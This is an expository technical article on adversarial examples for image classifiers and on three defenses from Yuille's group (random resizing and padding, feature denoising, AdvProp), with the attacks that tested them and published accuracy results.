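# Adversarial defenses from Alan Yuille's group: randomization, feature denoising and AdvProp

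## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks trained on many labeled photographs to assign new ones to a fixed list of classes. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier assign a picture to an absurd class instead of the right one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have been proposing attacks and defenses ever since.

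Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give a typical example in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. VGG, a widely used network at the time, correctly classifies a photograph of a king penguin. The researchers then add a perturbation, a small positive or negative number for each pixel, computed specifically for VGG. A person still sees the same penguin, but VGG now classifies the picture as a chihuahua. To make the perturbation visible in print, the researchers had to multiply it by ten and shift it toward mid-gray.

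Cihang Xie published three methods as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University with his adviser Alan Yuille, who has worked on mathematical theories of vision since the 1980s. The first resizes and pads each image at random. Zhishuai Zhang, also of Johns Hopkins, Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research and Zhou Ren of Snap contributed to it. A year later, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) filtered noise from the network's internal features. Xie did that work as an intern at Facebook AI Research, with Yuxin Wu, Laurens van der Maaten and Kaiming He. The third method, AdvProp, came out of his internship at Google with Mingxing Tan, Boqing Gong, Jiang Wang and Quoc Le. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial examples to raise ordinary accuracy. "Yuille's group" is a loose label, because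 only Xie and Yuille are on all three papers.

### Finding the perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to the true label y of an image x. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

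Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any of a pixel's three color values may change (an ℓ∞ bound). The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies x + δ.

The quickest way to attempt this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

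The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget in a single step. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude step to the near-linear behavior of neural networks. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. Shifting each by one brightness level out of 255 (ε = 1/255) changes the total by more than 1,000 times m, though no pixel visibly changes.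 Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes it makes to the total tend to cancel. The explanation also fits the observations that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable and that an adversarial example made for one network often works on another.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation on the same problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It runs as follows:

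1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

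In symbols, with Π for the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM overshoots. It could still get stuck at a poor local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

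### Yuille's view of the failures

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, reprint the penguin image and argue that adversarial examples arise partly because any dataset contains an infinitesimal fraction of all possible images. Infinitely many other images lie arbitrarily close to the training images, and there is a reasonable chance that the network will get some of them wrong. This explains why there are errors near the training images, but the linear account seems to better explain why one gradient step finds them so easily and why they carry over between networks.

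Yuille and Liu were more troubled by deep networks' over-sensitivity to context than by adversarial examples. They noted that an attacker can defeat any vision algorithm and that most of the alternatives would be easier to fool. As an example of over-sensitivity to context, when researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network labeled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu considered both failures "early warning signs" of a combinatorial explosion. A graphics program that renders one object from 13 settings, each with 1,000 possible values, can produce 10³⁹ images, whereas a person sees roughly a billion a year. If real scenes vary this much, no dataset can represent them, and average accuracy on a test set may mean little. A shorter version of the essay, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* in The Gradient,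 therefore recommends testing for the worst case, especially where a mistake could kill someone, as in self-driving cars or cancer diagnosis.

Yuille has since become more hopeful about data. In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) still blame networks' vulnerability to invisible perturbations on datasets that are too small. But they suggest that for some tasks, the enormous datasets used to train today's foundation models (large networks that serve many tasks) may be big enough for nearly all real-world images. Their article reports no attacks on such models. Good results on natural photographs would not show that the vulnerability has gone, because an attacker searches for the images on which a model fails.

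### Adversarial training

The most direct defense is to put adversarial examples into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, generating new perturbations as the network changed. They weighted the losses on clean and perturbed images equally. On MNIST, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues restated adversarial training as a min-max problem:

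minimize over θ the average, over training images, of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each image that the attack can find. If the loss were small for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it, and the guarantee is only as good as that approximation. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks at larger budgets on examples from FGSM, a weaker attack, the networks learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of perturbations but showed no resistance to PGD.

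Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to finish before each update of the weights. An attack of n steps multiplies the computation by roughly n. For feature denoising, Xie and colleagues used 30 steps. Training their 101-layer baseline network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, took 38 hours on 128 graphics processors, or nearly 4,900 processor-hours.

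Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In the AdvProp experiments on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%, even though the training attack had a small budget and took only five steps. The same paper reports losses of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet in earlier work.

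Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked nine defenses from a single conference. The PGD version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported. This is real protection, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

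### What a robustness figure must state

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so it is meaningful only when the attack is specified. Mądry and colleagues measured the following on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 brightness levels for every attack.

| Attack | Where the attacker computes the gradients | Accuracy |
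|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

A reader who saw only the second row would think the network was almost immune to attack. To prevent such misunderstandings, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defense paper to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may do. They argue that without one, a defense's claim is either impossible to disprove or trivially easy to disprove.

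**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, as in the last three rows of the table, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker does not, but definitions of the term vary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines black-box attackers as people who can observe only the model's outputs. In the table, black-box attackers instead build examples on another network and hope that these transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attacks, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that withstands white-box attackers should also withstand black-box ones, but a defense that withstands only black-box attackers has not been shown to withstand white-box ones.

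An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a chosen class. To run PGD toward a target, the attacker computes the loss with the target label and decreases it instead of increasing it. Hitting a given target is harder, so a defense looks better under targeted attacks. Targeted attacks still make sense on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar, and, as Athalye and colleagues point out, it means little if a network mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman. They therefore consider a successful targeted attack more meaningful for an attacker, and resistance to untargeted attacks harder for a defender to achieve. Feature denoising's white-box results on ImageNet come from targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes, so they are not comparable with untargeted results.

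Some papers give the perturbation budget ε in brightness levels from 0 to 255, and others give it as a fraction of the full range. The main budgets for the three methods are 4/255 (about 0.016), the largest in AdvProp's training; 8/255 (about 0.031), at which Athalye and colleagues attacked the randomization defense; and 16/255 (about 0.063), the budget for feature denoising. A few papers divide by 256, which makes no practical difference. Other attacks use an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the perturbation's squared entries, and no simple conversion makes their results comparable with these.

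Accuracy under attack depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the budget in the table. The digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can ignore large changes of shade. Color photographs have no such margin. Leaving out images that the network misclassified before any attack also raises the score.

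Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of the network in the table by another 4.2 points. A single-step test can be badly misleading. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can be that accurate against every attack within this budget, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same uniform gray.

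The hardest requirement, beyond a complete list of settings, is to test the defense with adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues insist on these attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defense in order to break it. Existing attacks were tuned against existing defenses, and a new defense may stop them without removing adversarial examples. The defender has to show that no attack works, so one successful attack is enough to refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues do let a defender keep some things secret, such as random choices made afresh for each image, provided that the attacker knows how the defense makes them. This rule applies to a defense that resizes and pads its input at random.

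## Random resizing and padding of the input image

The defense that Xie and colleagues presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations leaves the classifier alone and changes only the picture that enters it. For a network that normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 at random and resize the image to r by r pixels.
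2. Pad the image with zeros to 331 by 331 pixels, choosing its position in the larger square at random.
3. Classify the result with the original network.

The method resizes and pads each input image at random, using a new random size and padding every time, even for a repeated image. It needs no retraining and adds very little computation, so anyone can put it in front of an existing network.

An image of side r can sit in 332 − r positions from left to right and in as many from top to bottom. At 330 pixels this gives 2² = 4 patterns, and at 299 pixels it gives 33² = 1,089. The total over all sizes is

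2² + 3² + … + 33² = 12,528

and an attacker cannot know in advance which of these patterns the network will see.

### Why a shift of one pixel can undo an attack

An iterative attack refines its perturbation over many steps against one network and one exact alignment of the pixels. Xie and colleagues argued that the perturbation therefore overfits. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, and padding shifts them relative to the grid on which the network samples the image, so the finely tuned pixel changes no longer line up with that grid.

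They tested this using only four patterns. They placed 330-pixel images in the four possible positions on a 331-pixel square, built adversarial examples that worked in three of the positions, and tested the network on the fourth. The attack was Carlini-Wagner (C&W), an iterative method that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Inception-v3, a standard Google image classifier, had 0.8% accuracy on the three positions used in the attack and 70.2% on the fourth. In a separate test, enlarging the attacked image by one pixel brought accuracy to 97.8%.

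Part of this may be explained by how the attacks work. C&W and DeepFool, the two iterative attacks in the paper, look for the smallest perturbation that works, so their examples may lie only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push them back. Xie and colleagues did not test an iterative attack like PGD that uses the full perturbation allowed.

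### The original results

The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly, so accuracy was 100% before any attack or defense. Adding the random layers lowered it to between 97.3% (Inception-v3) and 99.3% (Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger network). One of the four was a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, in which the training data include adversarial examples made against several other networks.

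Xie and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. A "vanilla" attacker does not know about the random layers and attacks the network without them. A "single-pattern" attacker knows about them and prepares for one pattern, the unresized image in the center of the square. An "ensemble-pattern" attacker prepares for 21 patterns: five positions at each of four sizes, plus one image that fills the square. This last attack was so slow that they ran it on only 500 images. The table gives the accuracy of the defended networks. FGSM here can change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels.

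| Attacker | Inception-v3, C&W | Inception-v3, FGSM | Adversarially trained network, C&W | Adversarially trained network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 96.9% | 52.4% | 98.8% | 94.3% |
| Single-pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| Ensemble-pattern | 62.9% | 32.8% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

The last row is a warning about the defense, though Xie and colleagues read it as proof that the defense works even against a very strong attack. The defense can produce only 20 of the 21 patterns, because the image that fills the square is one pixel too large. Those 20 are 0.16% of the defense's 12,528 patterns. When the attacker prepared for this small sample, Inception-v3 lost more than a third of its accuracy under C&W, so a perturbation that works on a few varied patterns evidently works on many that the attacker never tried. The experiment did not show how far accuracy would fall with 50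 or 500 patterns.

Inception-v3 also had lower accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack (32.8%) than under the iterative C&W attack (62.9%). Many steps should do at least as much damage as one, and Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the symptoms of a defense that disrupts the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. The comparison is loose, because FGSM uses its full perturbation budget while C&W tries to keep the perturbation as small as possible, but the result was a reason to try a better iterative attack.

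Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider every possible pattern. They ruled it out as "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

The defense had meanwhile done very well in a public competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Entrants submitted 107 defenses and 156 attacks, and the organizers ran them against each other on 5,000 unpublished images. The largest change allowed to any pixel varied at random between 4, 8, 12 and 16 brightness levels. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defenses, so this was a black-box test.

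Xie, Yuille and their co-authors entered the adversarially trained network with the random layers in front. They narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330 pixels and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image, each with a 50% chance of flipping the image left to right. The entry classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly and came second. The same network without these additions classified 77.3% correctly and ranked 56th. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, had introduced this network, and most of the top entries built on it.

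The gain of 15 points is real, though some of it may come from averaging 30 predictions. The score is an average over attacks, many of them weak, whereas a real attacker would choose one that works. Against the attack that reduced its accuracy most, the entry scored 25.2%, compared with 1.9% for the bare network and 11.8% for the contest's winner. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from the team that placed 24th.

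Sangxia Huang, who took second place in both attack tracks, averaged gradients over several random distortions of the image, which was close to the idea that later defeated the defense. Huang did this so that the perturbation would work on unfamiliar networks.

### Averaging the gradient over the random choices

Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defense makes useless to standard attacks without eliminating the adversarial examples. Randomization is one way to produce them. The gradient an attacker computes for one random size and position is correct for that choice but only partly correct for the next.

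Their remedy was expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye and others had developed earlier. The attacker stops trying to beat a particular pattern and maximizes the average loss over all of them. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a handful of random samples is enough to estimate it:

∇ E_t[ L(θ, t(x), y) ] = E_t[ ∇L(θ, t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇L(θ, t_j(x), y)

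Here t is a random resizing and padding, and t_1 to t_m are m independent draws. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw m patterns from the same distribution that the defense uses.
2. Apply each pattern to the current image, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's own pixels. This is possible because resizing and padding are differentiable.
3. Average the m gradients, take an ordinary PGD step, and return to step 1 with new patterns.

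The attack can sample from the 12,528 patterns instead of trying them all. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the attack on this defense used 30 patterns per step for 1,000 steps. The total of 30,000 gradients per image takes a lot of computation but is feasible.

Athalye and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 8 brightness levels. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten random draws. Every attack hit its target class. Xie and colleagues' own worst result for Inception-v3, in the table above, was 32.8%, against FGSM with a larger budget of 10 levels.

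Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 network with normal training. They reported no test of the defense combined with ensemble adversarial training, the version that Xie and colleagues recommended and entered in the contest. In Athalye and colleagues' published results, an asterisk marks the defense as one whose inventors propose adding adversarial training, and a note refers readers to the text for full numbers, but the text gives none for this combination. In their conference slides, they answer "Not usually" to the question of whether they had tried the defenses with adversarial training, and add that the combination is sometimes worse than adversarial training alone.

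So the 0.0% does not strictly apply to the contest entry, but the entry is very unlikely to have survived the attack. In Xie and colleagues' own experiment, C&W reduced the adversarially trained network without the random layers to 0.9% accuracy. The entry's resistance to white-box iterative attacks therefore came almost entirely from the randomization, which EOT is designed to neutralize.

### How little the randomness cost the attacker

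The attacker did not even need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran the attack with one random pattern per step instead of 30, and with 200 steps instead of 1,000. It still succeeded on every image, using 200 gradients instead of 30,000. This version of the attack is plain PGD run through the defense. Each step draws a new pattern, so the errors of single draws cancel out over successive steps. Attacks without EOT also broke four other defenses that earlier researchers had broken with it, at success rates of 96% or more.

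More randomness does make EOT worthwhile. When Gao and colleagues defended a network by adding heavy random noise to the image, an attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten samples per step and 34.8% with one. But the network must still recognize such heavily altered images, so the defender usually trains it on them. The better it learns to ignore the alterations, the less they interfere with an attack. If the network were perfectly invariant, giving the same answer for every random draw, attacking it with the defense would be the same as attacking it without.

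Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a toy problem. The inputs are single numbers from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −1 and +1, and the classifier uses an input's sign to predict its class. The attacker may shift an input by up to 1. The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Robust accuracy in this table counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

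| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added, threshold unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise added, threshold refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Refitted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, which is 50% in every row. With these settings, the defense protects no additional inputs. Robust accuracy rises only because the classifier gets more inputs wrong before the attack, and those inputs are left out of the count.

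Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images when they applied up to six random transformations to pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Xie and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their networks, without any retraining, lost at most 2.7% of clean accuracy under random resizing and padding. By Gao and colleagues' reasoning, this is also a weakness, because a network that resizing barely affects gives an informed attacker nearly the same target as before.

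### Larger sets of random transformations

Later defenders responded by randomizing more. The best-known example, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies randomly selected distortions, including noise, color changes, swirls and JPEG compression, in random order. Its inventors reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tried to build the strongest defense of this type and then break it. They started with 33 kinds of transformation and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each one applies.

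On Imagenette, the tuned defense had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.8% accuracy under standard EOT at a budget of 16 brightness levels. Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%, so testing with standard EOT alone would have greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

The new attack still averages over random draws, but its gradient estimate varies less from one set of draws to the next. Standard EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the network's raw class scores first, then increase the gap between the highest wrong class and the right one. They also give more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections and use momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The defense kept 51% accuracy against the attack without momentum, and 23% against the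 attack with momentum but without the new loss.

They also tested random transformations combined with adversarial training, though not the combination used in the contest. On Imagenette, this reached 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 37.1% for ordinary adversarial training with PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 levels, it reached 41.3%, compared with 45.3%. The random transformations made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength against them and training was limited to 50.

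This result means that withstanding an attack with EOT isn't enough to show that a random defense works. EOT was enough to break random resizing and padding, but a more complicated random defense can withstand it and still give almost no protection.

### What randomness may still do against black-box attackers

Gao and colleagues do see a use for random preprocessing in hindering attackers who know little about it and can query the model only a few times. Such an attacker changes an image slightly, checks the model's output and keeps the change if it helps. When the output varies at random, the attacker struggles to tell whether the change helped or the result was due to chance.

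*DP-TRAE* (2025), which studies adversarial perturbations as a way to protect private photos, still includes random resizing and padding among the defenses it tests. Three query-based attacks succeeded against it on 16.8%, 23.4% and 32.6% of images. How long such protection lasts depends on what the attacker learns. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier work in which preprocessing made black-box attacks seven times less effective, until the attackers took it into account and overcame it easily. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), random resizing, padding and noise made object detection less accurate on images that were already noisy.

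Attackers who build their examples on another network need no queries, and here random resizing and padding has helped the attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, with Yuille again among the authors, moved the same operation into the attacker's loop:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(x_t), y)))

With probability one half, T randomly resizes and pads the image; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. This variety keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the attacker's own network. Unlike EOT, the attack uses only one random draw per step. The 200-step attack that Gao and colleagues used to break the group's defense is a version of the group's own attack with the probability set to one.

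When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 15 levels, examples made on Inception-v3 by a basic iterative attack fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time. Input diversity raised this to 35.5%, and adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Rotating or flipping the image worked less well than resizing and padding. Networks with ensemble adversarial training were much harder to fool with examples made on a single normally trained network, and the full method succeeded 7.0% to 35.2% of the time. Against the top defenses and official baselines from the NIPS contest, however, the enhanced attack averaged 73.0%, 6.6 points better than the contest's winning attack.

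In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used the method on the contest entry itself, with its adversarially trained network. They also smoothed the gradient with a filter 15 pixels wide, which approximates averaging it over many shifted copies of the image. Input diversity alone, using one normally trained network and changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels, made the entry misclassify 30.2% of images. Adding the smoothing raised this to 61.4%. The attacks did not use the defended model, so the entry had become vulnerable even under the rules of the contest in which it came second.

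Researchers still propose random defenses, but some now make narrower claims. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) is meant to stop only black-box attacks that use the model's output scores. Others still aim for white-box robustness, and their tests have become much more demanding. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) introduces a randomized network and tests it with EOT, increasingly long PGD runs, a gradient-free attack, and examples transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, the network has 86.8% clean accuracy and 76.1% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8 levels, with five random draws per step. Sitawarin and colleagues measured only 45.3% for adversarial training, though under a different attack. The PGD attack uses 500 gradients per run, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength against a heavily randomized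 defense. The 76.1% is therefore an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, and a longer or better-designed attack could lower it.

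## Denoising the features inside the network

Xie's second defense changes the network itself and uses no randomness, so the attacker has exact gradients and no random choices to average over, unlike in the attack that broke random resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues started from how an attack changes a network's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the network responds to one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture, at each position in the image. When ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, processes a clean photograph of a digital clock, the strong responses in a middle layer fall mostly on the informative parts of the picture. After a PGD attack with a budget of 16 brightness levels, the same map had strong responses all over the irrelevant parts too, and the network labeled the clock a space heater.

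The budget limits how much an attack can change each pixel, but not how much the features change as a result. The disturbance grows from layer to layer until false responses can outweigh true ones. Xie and colleagues could show this noise in pictures but found it difficult to measure, because adding a filter to a network and retraining it changes the scale of all its features, making noise levels hard to compare between networks. The evidence for denoising therefore comes from accuracy under attack.

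### The denoising block

A denoising block sits between two layers of the network. Its input is a set of feature vectors x_i, one for each position i, with one entry per feature map. The block works in three steps:

1. Filter the features, replacing each x_i with a weighted average y_i of the features at other positions.
2. Multiply y_i by a learned matrix W. This is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the feature maps at one position without looking at its neighbors.
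3. Add the result to the original input: z_i = x_i + W·y_i. This is a residual connection.

The filter that worked best was non-local means, a technique for cleaning up noisy photographs:

y_i = (1/C(x)) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The sum runs over every position j in the image. The weight f(x_i, x_j) depends on how similar the features at the two positions are, and C(x) normalizes the result. If a photograph contains a lot of grass, the features at each grassy spot become an average dominated by the other grassy spots. This averaging preserves what the spots have in common and partly cancels noise that differs between them.

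Xie and colleagues tried two kinds of weight:

- **Gaussian:** f(x_i, x_j) = exp(a(x_i)ᵀb(x_j) / √d), where a and b are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of feature maps. C(x) is the sum of the weights, so they add up to 1.
- **Dot product:** f(x_i, x_j) = x_iᵀx_j, and C(x) is the number of positions. This version has nothing to learn, and its weights need not add up to 1.

The Gaussian version is nearly the same computation as self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models. The denoising block averages the features x_j directly, without the learned transformation that a transformer first applies to each one.

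Three simpler filters use only a small neighborhood, such as three by three positions. The bilateral filter uses the same weights as non-local means, the mean filter weights all neighbors equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each feature map. Any of these filters can erase useful detail along with the noise. The residual connection keeps the original features, and the learned weights W determine how much of the filtered version to mix in.

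### The training recipe

An attacker who knows the filter can design noise to get through it, so the blocks have to learn alongside the rest of the network through adversarial training. Xie and colleagues added four blocks to ResNet-152, one at the end of each of its four main stages, and trained it as follows:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 images, 32 on each of 128 graphics processors, and pick a random wrong class for each image.
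2. Run 30 PGD steps of one brightness level toward that class, with a budget of 16. Start from a random point within the budget for 80% of batches and from the clean images for the rest.
3. Update the weights once, using only the attacked images.

Training went through the dataset 110 times, and the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten after 35, 70 and 95 passes. ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks took about 52 hours to train, or nearly 6,700 processor-hours.

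### Where the improvement came from

The abstract compares the new method's 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack with 27.9% for the best earlier method, adversarial logit pairing. That method trains a network to give similar class scores to a clean image and its attacked version. Denoising accounts for less than half of the difference. The attacks in this table are white-box PGD with random target classes and a perturbation budget of 16.

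| Network | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial logit pairing | – | 27.9% | – |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Of the 27.8 points between the first and last rows, 24.6 came from a different network and a better implementation of adversarial training. The denoising blocks added 3.2 points at 10 steps and 3.4 at 2,000. The gain did not shrink as the attack got longer, so the blocks were probably not just slowing the attacker down. The attack made little progress between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so more steps would probably not have changed the result much.

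The denoising blocks raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, almost as much as they raised robust accuracy. Dividing robust by clean accuracy suggests that about 84% of the baseline's correct answers remained correct after ten attack steps, compared with 85% for the denoising network. At 2,000 steps, the figures are 63% and 65%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the network learning better under adversarial training, and less from removing noise during an attack. Both networks remained far below the 79% clean accuracy they reach with ordinary training, where the blocks made no significant difference to ResNet-152.

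Extra parameters do not explain the gain. Xie and colleagues also trained "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but leave out the filter. Under white-box attack, every filter did better than the null blocks, including the mean and median filters, which add no parameters of their own. All the filters also did better than four ordinary residual blocks.

The filter depends on the other parts of the block, however. Removing the 1×1 convolution reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% at 10 steps, slightly below the network with no blocks, and from 45.5% to 36.8% at 100 steps. Without the residual connection, the network failed to train.

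### The CAAD 2018 contest

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 followed the NIPS contest in which random resizing and padding had come second. Its scoring was much stricter, since a defense earned credit for an image only if it correctly classified every version produced by the 48 attackers. The attackers could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, twice the limit in Xie and colleagues' training, but they did not know the defenses.

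An entry based on feature denoising won with 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and all the other teams scored below 10%. The winning entry used a different network, ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after every residual block, so its lead does not show how much the denoising contributed.

In a separate, more informative test, Xie and colleagues used the same scoring rule against the five best attacks from the 2017 contest, all of them black-box. The 2017 winner, which removes noise from the pixels before classification, scored 0.04%. ResNet-152 with adversarial training scored 43.1%, which again shows how much the training contributed. Adding four null blocks raised this to 44.1%. Four non-local blocks, which average over the whole image, raised it to 46.4%, and using them throughout the network raised it to 49.5%. The local filters, which average over a small neighborhood, scored between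 43.6% and 44.4%, little or no better than the null blocks.

### What an untargeted attack does

All the white-box results above come from attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. Xie and colleagues stated this clearly and were following earlier ImageNet studies, but random targets make the defender's task much easier than untargeted attacks do. An untargeted attacker can aim for whichever of the 999 wrong classes is closest, while a random target is the closest class only about once in a thousand tries.

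Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the difference on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their untargeted attack widens the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one. It runs for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and succeeds if any run does. They tested Xie and colleagues' published networks at a budget of 16/255 and trained their own versions at 4/255.

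| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

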